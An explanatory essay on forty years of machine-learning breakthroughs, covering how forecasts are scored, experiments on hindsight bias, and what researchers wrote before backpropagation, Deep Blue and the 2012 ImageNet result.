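# Forty years of progress in machine learning, and how to judge which breakthroughs could have been foreseen

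## What has changed in machine learning since the 1980s, and what it means to foresee a breakthrough

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which programs acquire abilities from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. In the 1980s it was a research subject with few practical uses. By 2026, machine-learning systems were writing software, holding conversations and proving theorems. Some results came years before most specialists expected them, while others did not arrive by the dates their promoters had announced.

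A breakthrough is a new method or ability that most informed people at the time regarded as a large step. Hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable once one knows it, makes it hard to settle whether anyone could have foreseen a particular breakthrough. The question is also hard because people who argue about a past forecast often mean different things by "foresee".

### The machines

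A neural network is a program made of many simple units, loosely inspired by nerve cells and arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before it, combines them and passes a number on. Every connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the other. These weights hold everything the network has learned. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network for images, whose first layers may learn to detect edges and simple shapes while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. The network develops its edge detectors during training, without anyone programming them.

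Training a network means adjusting its weights to improve its answers. The network receives an example, say a photograph of a leopard, and gives an answer. An algorithm measures the error, changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, and goes on to the next example. The hard part is working out how much each weight contributed to the error. Backpropagation does this by starting from the error at the output and working back through the layers. Several groups discovered the method, and *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), published in *Nature*, made it popular. The article showed that units in the middle of a network came to represent useful features of the task, although nobody had specified what they should represent.

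Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Researchers often count it in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The network that won a famous image-recognition contest in 2012 trained for five to six days on two video-game graphics cards. According to Bengio and colleagues, a leading model now trains for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

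That contest used a benchmark called ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, which lets researchers compare AI systems over time. Contestants' programs learned from about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories and then labelled new ones. An answer counted as an error if the right label was not among the program's five best guesses. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) reports an error rate of 15.3% for their network, against 26.2% for the runner-up. However, a good benchmark score often overstates how useful a system will be in real work.

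A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text, mostly to predict the next word. Developers then train it further, for instance by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Reasoning models and agents came later. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better when they can use more compute on those steps. Agents are models with extra software that lets them plan and act, for example by running programs or using websites.

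### A short timeline

- **1986:** Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularise backpropagation.
- **1997:** IBM's *Deep Blue*, a chess computer that relies on brute-force calculation, beats the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match.
- **2012:** A neural network wins the ImageNet contest by a wide margin.
- **2016:** AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, in a match that its owner covered in Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016).
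- **2017:** Researchers at Google publish the transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models.
- **2020:** The company OpenAI releases GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (weights and similar learned numbers).
- **2022:** OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30.
- **2024:** OpenAI announces o1, a reasoning model, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024).
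- **2025 and 2026:** Agents take on longer and longer pieces of programming and research.
- **2026:** AI systems solve famous open problems in mathematics.

### Four things a person can foresee

Someone who claims to have foreseen ChatGPT may mean that they thought it possible for a computer to one day hold a fluent conversation, that they had the date roughly right, or that they picked the method, a large network that learns to predict text and then learns from human ratings. They may also mean that they foresaw its considerable effect. *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025), a page by the editors of HISTORY.com, credits the chatbot with records as the fastest-growing technology product in history.

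A person can foresee one of these without foreseeing the others. Possibility is the easiest to be right about, because a prediction that something will happen "one day" has no deadline to miss. The effect can be uncertain even to someone who knows everything about the machine. When OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT, it said the training was the same as for InstructGPT, an earlier model, apart from slight differences in how it collected the data. The underlying model had finished training early that year. Someone who knew all this would still have had to guess how many people would want to use ChatGPT.

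Backpropagation itself shows how method and date can come apart. Its advocates in the 1980s expected great things of networks with many layers that learned from examples, and those networks did eventually win. But they did not win in the 1980s. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that such networks, the very ones that should have given the most impressive results, proved very difficult to train, and that many researchers concluded the task was simply too hard. What the networks had lacked, they write, was far more labelled data and "hugely more computation". So the advocates were right about the method and wrong by decades about the date, while the doubters were right about the near future and wrong about what was possible. (This is the winners' recollection, written after the fact, and Hinton had been one of the advocates. It illustrates the distinction well enough, but it is weak evidence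 about what each camp actually believed in 1986.)

### Foreseeable on what evidence?

A breakthrough was foreseeable on a given date if the evidence available then justified giving it a substantial probability, whether or not anyone did. This probability is *P*(*E* | *K*), where *E* is the event and *K* is the knowledge that existed at the time. The description of *E* needs to include a deadline and be precise enough to check whether the event happened.

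On this definition, a lucky guess does not make an event foreseeable. An event that surprised everyone may still have been foreseeable, since everyone may have overlooked something already in print. Whether an event was foreseeable also depends on the date one picks. In 1986 nobody had millions of labelled photographs or graphics chips that could train a large network on them. By 2011 both existed, so there was a much stronger case for expecting a result like that of 2012, whatever people thought at the time. How large a probability counts as "substantial" is a matter of taste, so it is usually more useful to debate how probable the event was than whether that probability was "substantial".

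One also has to specify whose knowledge *K* is. Public evidence is what an attentive outsider could have found, such as papers, benchmark scores and released products. Insider evidence includes what a laboratory's staff know but have not published, and the difference can be large. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the language model GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and the company began recruiting outside experts to test it that month. OpenAI's researchers knew part of the result even sooner, because early in the training run they had predicted the model's final error from much smaller runs. OpenAI had already had GPT-4 for three months when it released the less capable ChatGPT in November 2022, and it did not release GPT-4 to the public until March 2023.

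An outsider who in October 2022 gave a 10% chance to a model as capable as GPT-4 appearing within a year may have read the public evidence well. People inside OpenAI already knew that a model could be that capable, and only had its release date left to forecast.

The gap persists in 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a chart of Anthropic's public and internal models. Brinton used it in *If it's not safe for the public* to calculate that the internal models scored about five points higher on average than the public ones on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. The chart dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it, so the few people who trained it knew even earlier. Private access also changes insiders' forecasts. Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*, quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product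 Codex, as writing that the company's Astra model raised productivity so much before its general release that his team moved some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux has a product to promote, but a changed schedule is at least a more concrete sign than praise.

Some systems may never be released. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that a company can use a model internally for its entire lifetime, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that staff at both companies worry about releasing models they already have. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) interviewed researchers about what laboratories would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected laboratories to keep such models to themselves and a fifth expected public release.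 Participants also named pressures against secrecy, including the need to earn money, leaks, and a culture of boasting about capabilities. Outsiders therefore learn something about unreleased models, but late and in a form that is hard to check. An insider's later claim that the laboratory saw a result coming is also hard to check, unless somebody kept a dated record.

### Probabilities, and how to score them

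No outcome can refute the forecast that "machines may soon write good software." A probability forecast about a specific event is more useful, such as a 20% chance that the score on a named benchmark will pass 90% before the end of next year. The forecast question must also resolve, meaning that a known outcome settles it under rules fixed in advance.

Forecasters asked when an event will happen often report a median, the date by which they think it is as likely as not to have happened. Someone whose median is 2040 isn't predicting that the event will happen that year, and may well see a 15% chance of it by 2030. For a group, the median is the middle answer. If five people give probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20%, 60% and 90%, the median is 20%, even though two of them think the event is more likely than not.

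A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about one in five of the events given a 20% chance should occur. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) compared 85 forecasts of rain at the US Weather Bureau with the weather that followed. When the stated chance was below 20%, rain fell 7% of the time, which is consistent with good calibration. When it was 80% or more, rain fell only half the time. The forecasters could tell wetter days from drier ones, but they were far too confident when they predicted rain.

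Calibration alone does not make a forecast good. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and tells nobody anything about tomorrow. Brier therefore proposed a score that also rewards telling the days apart. In its usual modern form, the Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

*B* = (1/*n*) Σ (*p* − *x*)²

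Here *n* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the probability given to each event, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not. Brier's own version also counted the gap for the event not happening, so his scores are twice as large.

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
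|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Because the error is squared, forecasters get their lowest expected score by announcing the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but announces *p*, their expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The announcement affects only the first term, which is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes the chance is 20% can expect a score of 0.16 if they announce 20%, 0.20 if they announce 0%, and 0.25 if they announce 50%.

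A score also needs a baseline for comparison, because easy questions produce low scores for everyone. Brier gave an example of ten real forecasts, with rain on three of the days. On the modern scale, the forecasts scored about 0.10 on average, while a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21.

A forecaster who gave a 20% chance to a breakthrough that then happened may have judged the chance correctly, despite a poor score of 0.64. Events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, and this may have been one of those times. Strictly, a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%.

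A single event can still favour one forecaster over another. If one forecaster gave it a 20% chance and a rival gave it 60%, the event was three times as likely on the rival's view, and an observer with no earlier preference should now favour the rival by three to one. That is some evidence, but hardly enough to ruin a reputation. If the first forecaster had said 1%, the ratio would be sixty to one, so a single surprise can badly damage the credibility of a very confident denial.

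We need a long series of forecasts to judge the moderate probabilities that careful people tend to give. Suppose someone gives 20% to each of ten unrelated breakthroughs. On average two will happen, but even if every one of those probabilities is right, there is about one chance in nine that none will. Five or more would be good evidence that the probabilities were too low, since that should happen only about three times in a hundred. Weather forecasters can collect ten cases in a fortnight, but machine learning produces only a handful of breakthroughs in a decade. Those breakthroughs are also related. Several depended on the same growth in compute, so a person who misjudged that growth would have been wrong about many of them at once.

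## Experiments on how knowing the outcome changes judgment

Machine learning produces so few breakthroughs that people usually argue about them one at a time and after the fact. They look at the evidence available in 2011 or 2021 and ask how likely the result seemed then. They already know the outcome, and psychologists have studied since the 1970s how such knowledge affects judgment.

### A war in Nepal

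Baruch Fischhoff ran the best-known experiments for his doctorate in Jerusalem. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes how students read a passage of about 150 words on the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some facts in the passage favored the British and others favored the Gurkhas. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely in mountains that suited their raids. The British commanders were used to fighting on plains, and their officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses".

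The war could end in four ways: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that reported one of the outcomes as true, with a different outcome for each group. The British had won, so three of these groups read something false. Everyone then estimated the probability of each outcome based on the passage and rated how relevant each fact had been.

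| Outcome | Average probability from students who did not know the outcome | Average probability from students who read that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff repeated the test with other students and three more cases: a near-riot in Atlanta and two patients in psychotherapy. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had read that it happened, an average of 10.8 percentage points higher.

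In other words, reading that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it. Someone who would have said 20% beforehand moves from odds of 1:4 to 2:4, or 33%, and someone who would have said 5% moves to about 10%. A bias of this size matters, but it does not make a far-fetched idea seem obvious. Only about 2% of the students who had read an outcome called it certain.

The outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. On a seven-point scale, students who read that the British had won rated the relevance of the officers' hard-earned caution at 5.8. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1, and those who weren't told the outcome rated it at 4.3. Historians of machine learning run the same risk. The 1986 paper on backpropagation now looks like one of the central papers of its decade, partly because the method succeeded, and it takes some effort to see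 backpropagation as one of several promising lines of work at the time.

This could still be ordinary learning, since someone who hears that the British won may sensibly raise their estimate of how well regular armies do in mountains. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, separate learning from bias with the example of a doctor who misses a tumour on an X-ray. If a later X-ray shows the tumour clearly, the patient's current doctor should use it, but it would be unfair to use it to judge what the first doctor should have seen. Similarly, the success of large language models is good evidence about what the next one will do, but it tells us little about whether a sceptic in 2015 was unreasonable.

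Fischhoff's second experiment therefore asked 80 students to answer as they would have "had you not known what happened". This instruction made little difference. In 13 of 16 comparisons, they still gave the reported outcome a higher probability than students who had not been told it, and the average shift was 9.2 points. But the Gurkha war, the example most retellings use, showed almost no effect this time. Students asked to ignore a reported British victory gave it a probability of 29.8%, against 29.4% from those who had not been told the outcome. Fischhoff attributed this to sampling error, which is plausible with 15 to 20 people in a group.

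In a third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who had not known the outcome. Those of the 94 who knew an outcome overestimated the others' answers for it by 8.7 points on average. Anyone who says today that researchers ten years ago must have seen a breakthrough coming is in a similar position.

### Remembering a forecast

Psychologists call Fischhoff's method the hypothetical design, because people who know the outcome are asked to judge as if they did not. It compares different people, so it can't show whether anyone misreports their own past view. The memory design can, because the same person makes a forecast, learns the outcome, and later tries to recall the forecast.

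Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, studied how people remembered their predictions about President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Just before the trips, students estimated the probability of events such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they tried to remember their estimates. Bernstein and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward And Forward on Hindsight Bias*, recount that people who had thought the Mao meeting unlikely later remembered thinking it likely.

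The bias was reversed for events that people believed had not happened. They remembered giving those events lower probabilities than they actually had. So hindsight should also affect how people judge failed predictions. Once a machine has failed to appear by the promised date, the promise can look more obviously foolish than it did when it was made.

Many events that the students had called extremely unlikely or impossible took place, but according to the forecasts they remembered making, almost none of what happened was a surprise. Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes the extreme case as "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future". People who forget how often they were surprised have little reason to allow for a wider range of outcomes in their next forecast.

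### Judging scientific results

Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, asked people about scientific experiments rather than wars and state visits. In one experiment, researchers injected a female rat with blood from a mother rat and watched for maternal behaviour. In another, they treated a hurricane with a chemical that might strengthen or weaken it.

People who learned the result of the experiment found it less surprising than people who only imagined that result expected to find it. They also thought a repeat of the experiment was more likely to give the same result. This second measure deals well with the objection about learning. A first result is evidence about what a repeat will show, but both groups were reasoning from the same first result. One group believed it was real and the other only supposed it was, so the extra confidence had no obvious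 justification.

This is the closest laboratory match to judging whether a research breakthrough was foreseeable, but the match is loose. The participants judged small experiments with two possible outcomes and no deadline. A forecaster in 2019 who wondered about fluent chatbots had to consider many more possibilities, including that nobody would try to build them.

### Do the findings hold up?

Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated both studies closely and found the bias in each. They measured it with *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. The average *d* was 0.60 in the repeat of Fischhoff's second experiment, with 890 participants, and 0.40 in the repeat of Slovic and Fischhoff's first experiment, with 608. If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.60 means that the average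 person who knew the outcome gave it a higher probability than about 73% of those who did not.

Seda and colleagues (2025), however, found no significant difference between people who knew an outcome and people who did not. In *Hindsight Bias*, they repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and preregistered the study, meaning that they published their plan before they collected the data. When they pooled all comparisons, *d* was 0.12, which would put the average informed person above only 55% of the uninformed. The reported interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is strangely lopsided around that figure, so one of the numbers may be a misprint.

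The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a catalogue of repeated studies, lists two failed replications and one successful one for *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. The two failures are probably the same study entered twice. One is listed under Seda and the other under Pinto, but the sentence quoted from Pinto matches one in the abstract of Seda's paper almost word for word. *Inaction Inertia Effect* (2026), another Brazilian replication, lists Leonardo Restani Seda Pinto as an author, so both surnames may belong to one person.

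That still leaves one large success and one sizeable failure on the same experiment. Chance does not explain this well, because an effect of 0.60 should have been visible among 431 people, and even the top of the Brazilian interval is well below that. The studies differed in country and language. Participants may also have understood the instruction differently, since it is strange to be asked to read a fact and then answer as if you had not read it.

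Some evidence suggests that the instruction matters. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, gave 90 people the research scenarios from 1977. People who did not know the result gave it 49.8% on average, while people who had just read it gave it 58.9% despite being told to ignore it, which is the usual bias (*d* = 0.36). When the experimenters asked the informed group again with the result removed from the page, the average fell to 49.2%, even though the participants still knew the result. Salmen and colleagues argue that when an experimenter displays an outcome prominently, people assume they are supposed to use it, even if they are told not to.

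If this reading is right, people can disregard a known outcome more easily than Fischhoff thought, but it would be a mistake to rely heavily on it.

The scenarios had only two outcomes, so by answering 50% anyone could match the average estimate of people who weren't told the result. There is no such default for estimating how likely it was, in 2019, that a chatbot like ChatGPT would appear within three years. The first answers also affected later ones. When 64 of the participants judged the scenarios again two weeks later, those whose last answer had been biased still gave the true result a probability of 63%, against 54% for the others.

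Hindsight bias is probably real, moderate in size and sensitive to how one asks the question. Consistent with this, an older pooled analysis by Christensen-Szalanski (1991) found an overall correlation of 0.17 (a *d* of about 0.35) and estimated that the bias would change the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people, depending on the task.

### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Roese and Vohs distinguish three mistakes that are all called "hindsight bias": a distorted memory of one's forecast ("I said it would happen"), a belief that the event was inevitable ("It had to happen") and a belief that one could have foreseen it ("I knew it would happen"). A person can make one of these mistakes without the others. For example, a researcher may think that large networks were bound to succeed, given enough compute, and still admit that they had no idea at the time.

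They can even move in opposite directions. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (Groß and Bayen, 2021), 91 people listened to 16 everyday stories, such as a visit to the dentist, and imagined themselves in each. Before hearing the ending, they rated from 0 to 100 how well they expected things to turn out, how predictable the ending was and how far it was already settled. Then they heard a good or bad ending, rated its predictability again and recalled their original expectation.

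Recalled expectations moved 7.2 points towards the ending, consistent with hindsight bias. But ratings of foreseeability fell by 12.6 points and ratings of inevitability by 8.5, and both fell further after bad endings. Groß and Bayen point out that the stories gave no reasons for their endings, which made it hard to see them as inevitable. Participants had also been optimistic beforehand, so some had drawn the fair, unbiased conclusion that they were worse at predicting than they had thought.

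People who admit that a result surprised them may still misremember how likely they had thought it was. Someone can truthfully say that a result astonished them and still recall giving it a 15% chance when they had given it 5%.

### When the outcome is a shock

Breakthroughs by definition surprise most informed people, so it matters how surprise affects hindsight. Mazursky and Ofir (1990), in *I could never have expected it to happen*, reported that after very unexpected events people shifted their remembered predictions away from the outcome. Their later paper, *Does a surprising outcome reinforce or reverse the hindsight bias?*, explained that people infer from their surprise that they cannot have expected the event. If they rely on that inference too much, they underrate what they knew.

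Researchers dispute the evidence for a full reversal. Mark and Mellor, in *we don't expect it happened*, objected that the 1990 experiments had asked people to rate the quality of a product rather than judge how likely an event was. Mazursky and Ofir (1996) replied in *"I knew it all along" under all conditions?* and stood by the claim that strong surprise can remove the bias or reverse it.

The search for an explanation may reconcile the two patterns. People look for a reason when an outcome surprises them. According to Roese and Vohs, surprise can strengthen hindsight bias, but only if people find a coherent story that explains the outcome. If they find none, they stay baffled and keep saying that nobody could have known.

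This suggests that a machine learning breakthrough could look more foreseeable after ten years than in its first week. Right after the ImageNet contest of 2012, a specialist in computer vision might have felt only shock. Today there is a tidy explanation that the result came from combining labelled photographs, graphics chips and an old training method. That explanation may well be correct, but it became easy to give only after someone had shown that the combination worked, and a person who learns it first will struggle to imagine 2011 without it. Written histories may spread the effect, since the dissertation *I knew it all along* found that authors' hindsight bias showed up in what they wrote and that reading a distorted article could increase readers' own bias. The Nixon study followed people for at most six months, so it is an extrapolation to say that a breakthrough looks more foreseeable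 after a decade.

### What helps

Fischhoff concludes in his retrospective that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, and that helping them reconstruct their past perspective might work better. Salmen and colleagues explained the bias to their participants in advance and still found it. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 people remembered their confidence before a task as closer to their later performance than it had been, and training in judging their own performance made no measurable difference.

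A better-supported remedy is to ask how things could have turned out differently. In the 1977 study, people who had to explain how the experiment might have produced the opposite result showed less bias, though it did not disappear. The exercise counters the habit of seeing only the facts that fit the outcome. For large language models, one might imagine that bigger networks had stopped improving in 2019 and ask which papers people would now cite as early warnings.

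Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023), in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, may have found the same remedy by accident. They described four psychology studies to 278 people across two experiments, and expected those who knew the findings to be less surprised by them and more confident that a repeat would succeed. Only two of 16 comparisons showed a clear difference between groups. Everyone had explained an alternative finding just before giving the ratings, and Munnich and colleagues suspect that this removed the bias. But the group that did not know the findings had also explained why the true one might occur, which could instead have made it seem likelier to them and brought their ratings closer to the other group's.

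The remedy can backfire if people overdo it. Munnich and colleagues describe an experiment by Sanna and others that also used the Gurkha war. Participants who listed two thoughts about a different outcome judged that outcome more likely, while those who had to list ten judged it less likely, apparently because they took the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that it was implausible. So a short list of serious alternatives is probably better than a long one. Even then, nobody can check whether the corrected judgment is right, because the true probability of a unique event is unknown.

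If a researcher wrote down a forecast such as "10% by 2025" and dated it, nobody has to rely on what the researcher remembers. This only helps if someone looks the forecast up, and readers can learn little from one number about what a better-informed person could have concluded from the same evidence.

Writing a prediction down may also do less to reduce the feeling that a result was foreseeable than many scientists assume. In *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) asked 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences how expected their results seemed. Those who had preregistered their studies gave much the same answers as those who had not, with a correlation of −0.01. Blank and colleagues, as quoted in Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, suggest that psychologists have overestimated how general the bias is. The study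 is unusual in asking researchers about their own work, but they chose for themselves whether to preregister. They also rated their results only afterwards, so the study cannot show how much their views had changed. Its findings do not weaken the case for using written forecasts to check memory.

### Experts judging their own field

Most of the experiments above used students or online volunteers who spent a few minutes on a subject they knew little about. But Roese and Vohs list studies that found hindsight bias in professional work too, including medical diagnosis and auditing. Fischhoff's retrospective adds patent evaluation, where an examiner has to decide whether an invention would have been obvious before anyone made it, which is almost the same as deciding whether a breakthrough was foreseeable.

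It is less clear whether machine-learning researchers would show more or less bias than students. Researchers remember rival methods that looked just as promising and then failed, which should reduce the bias, but they can also quickly explain almost any result, which should increase it. Unlike students reading about Nepal, they also have reputations at stake. Those who dismissed neural networks in 2010 have a reason to say that nobody could have foreseen their success, while those who championed them have a reason to say that it was obvious.

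The laboratory numbers cannot be used to correct hindsight estimates either. If a researcher says today that GPT-3 had a 60% chance as seen from 2018, subtracting Fischhoff's 10.8 points would not give the true probability. His figure is an average over short passages about unfamiliar events, whereas people learn about real outcomes through years of news, papers and conversation. An expert's claim that a result was foreseeable may also be correct even if it is biased. Measuring the bias in this field would require collecting probabilities from machine-learning researchers before a result and asking the same people to recall them afterwards, which none of the studies above did.

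## What researchers wrote before the major breakthroughs

Nobody asked machine-learning researchers for probabilities before backpropagation or the ImageNet contest. But people wrote articles, made bets and gave interviews at the time, and a dated statement can't change to fit the outcome, as a memory can. Enough of these statements survive for five well-known breakthroughs to make them worth comparing. Some of the best stories survive only in later interviews, which need the same caution as any other recollection.

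### Backpropagation, 1986

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built perceptrons, networks whose units could output only 0 or 1. He trained a single layer with a rule that, when a unit's output was wrong, shifted its weights towards producing the right one. This worked for the output units because the experimenter knew what their outputs should be, but nobody knows the right output for a unit in the middle of a network. Liu describes in *backstory of backpropagation* how Rosenblatt wired his first layer at random and trained only the second.

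In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what these machines could not do. They also considered networks with more layers and reported "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That seems unfair, because Minsky and Papert presented it as a hunch. In a part of the sentence that the short quotation leaves out, they described confirming or rejecting their judgment as an important research problem. They went on to allow that somebody might discover a powerful theorem about learning in such networks.

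Most of the mathematics needed for backpropagation already existed. The method applies the chain rule of calculus from the output backwards, and control engineers had known a closely related calculation since the 1950s. The perceptron builders lacked a smooth unit. If a unit jumps from 0 to 1, a small change in a weight usually doesn't change the answer, so the experimenter can't tell which way to adjust the weight. If the unit follows a smooth curve instead, a small change in a weight has a small effect, which the chain rule can be used to calculate.

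According to Liu, Seppo Linnainmaa described the method now called backpropagation in 1970, in a Finnish master's thesis on rounding errors. Paul Werbos worked it out at Harvard around 1971 and used it in his 1974 doctoral thesis to fit a model of nationalism. David Rumelhart rediscovered it in 1982 without knowing of either man's work.

Almost everything known about how people received the idea comes from interviews in the 1990s. Werbos remembered that his thesis committee first doubted the method would work and later said it was too simple for a Harvard doctorate. He also remembered that Minsky refused his request for support because biologists held that a neuron sends only 0s and 1s, and nobody would believe two outsiders who disagreed. Geoffrey Hinton recalled that when Rumelhart told him about backpropagation, he argued that it would fail, partly because the network would get stuck in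 a local minimum, a state that every small adjustment makes worse even though better states exist. Hinton then spent over a year on a rival method, the Boltzmann machine, and his students were so attached to it that none of them would help him program backpropagation. Werbos's account needs some care because he had a claim to priority to defend. Hinton had less reason to invent his account, since it makes him look foolish.

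Liu also quotes a 1980s paper in which Werbos gave a technical reason to expect more from the new method, backpropagation. Minsky's earlier learning machine had tested changes to its variables by brute force, and learned the effect of only one variable per cycle. Backpropagation finds the effect of every weight in a single backward pass, so its advantage grows with the size of the network. For NETtalk, a mid-1980s network that learned to read text aloud, one pass did what would otherwise have taken 18,629 separate trials. Werbos was right about this advantage, and no one could train today's models without it.

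Backpropagation already existed in the 1970s, and a handful of people knew it. Hardly anyone foresaw its effect, perhaps not even Rumelhart. He recalled preparing slides on backpropagation and on another method for a meeting in 1983, then choosing at the last minute to present the other one.

### Chess, 1997

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would surpass the best human chess players within ten years, but it took forty. In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet John McCarthy and other AI researchers that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the deciding match in 1978 and collected the money. Levy's bet is a good model for a forecast because it had a precise event, a deadline and money at stake. It also committed him to very little about the long run, since it would have been a sensible bet even if he had been sure that a machine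 would beat him by 1990.

Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, wrote in *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) that computer chess progressed faster once programmers stopped trying to imitate people. Until the late 1970s, most researchers wanted programs to examine only the moves a thoughtful player would consider. A team at Northwestern University instead had its program calculate all the legal moves and replies, as far ahead as the computer could manage. Later measurements showed that each extra move of lookahead, counting each side's move separately, raised a program's rating by 200 to 300 points. A player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four.

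Hsu recalls that this steady relationship first made him believe that a machine could solve chess. It also allows a forecast that is rough but much more precise than "one day". Even when a program skips moves that are provably worse than one it has already examined, each extra move of lookahead in chess takes about six times as much calculation. If chips become a hundred times faster in a decade, as Hsu still expected in 2007, a sixfold gain takes about four years. Faster chips alone would then add 50 to 75 rating points a year, and a program 600 points behind the champion would catch up in eight to twelve years.

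The actual ratings did rise steadily. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the best program on a Swedish rating list at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. The largest one-year jump, in 2008, was worth about four years of normal progress. The list covers programs on standard hardware, though, while Deep Blue had 480 custom-built processors. An observer in 1990 could have predicted from the curve for ordinary computers that the champion would lose within a decade or two. The exact year depended on whether a company like IBM would pay for a special machine.

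Deep Blue's victory was the best foreseen of the five breakthroughs. By the 1980s an informed person could have predicted that it was possible, how it would be done and roughly when. Its effect on other fields was harder to predict. In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon, who wrote one of the first papers on computer chess, hoped the game would "act as a wedge in attacking other problems". But Deep Blue's builders had tuned it for chess with the help of grandmasters, and Hsu concedes that many people saw it as a solution to one narrow problem.

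### ImageNet, 2012

Chess programs had improved visibly for decades, but the image-recognition contest had no comparable run of progress before 2012. Its winners had an error rate of about 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011, so anyone extending that trend would have expected roughly 24% in 2012. The winning network that year had an error rate of 15.3%, while the runner-up, at 26.2%, about matched the previous year's winner.

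Minsky's later remarks about backpropagation, made before this event, were discouraging. Liu quotes the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, in which Minsky and Papert wrote that backpropagation was merely one way of choosing each small step, and had the same limits as any method that improves by small steps. In a 1991 interview Minsky said that it typically took 100,000 repetitions and that it "cannot learn anything difficult". The complaint about speed was fair at the time. Local minima turned out to matter much less in large networks than people had feared, but this was hard to discover without computers that could train such networks.

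By the 2000s most computer vision researchers had settled on a different approach, in which they designed by hand the features a program should look for, such as particular patterns of edges, and then applied a simple learning method to those features. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) traces the long dispute between neural network researchers and the symbolic school of AI, which had mocked neural networks. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images, on the grounds that using a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. This account again comes from the researchers whose approach won, but it fits what Minsky was saying in public in 1991.

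Hinton, LeCun and a few others kept working on neural networks throughout these years, so they evidently believed in the method. But it is hard to find a statement by any of them from before 2012 predicting that a network would win a large image-recognition contest by a given year.

In 2011 a Swiss team led by Dan Cireşan trained a neural network on graphics cards and won a contest in recognising German traffic signs, with better accuracy than human testers. The task was easier than ImageNet's, because traffic signs are designed to be easy to tell apart and the contest had only 43 kinds of them, compared with ImageNet's 1,000 categories. After this result, a careful outsider might have raised the chance of a neural network winning at ImageNet within a few years from very low to respectable, but expecting a win the next year, by more than ten percentage points, would have taken unusual confidence.

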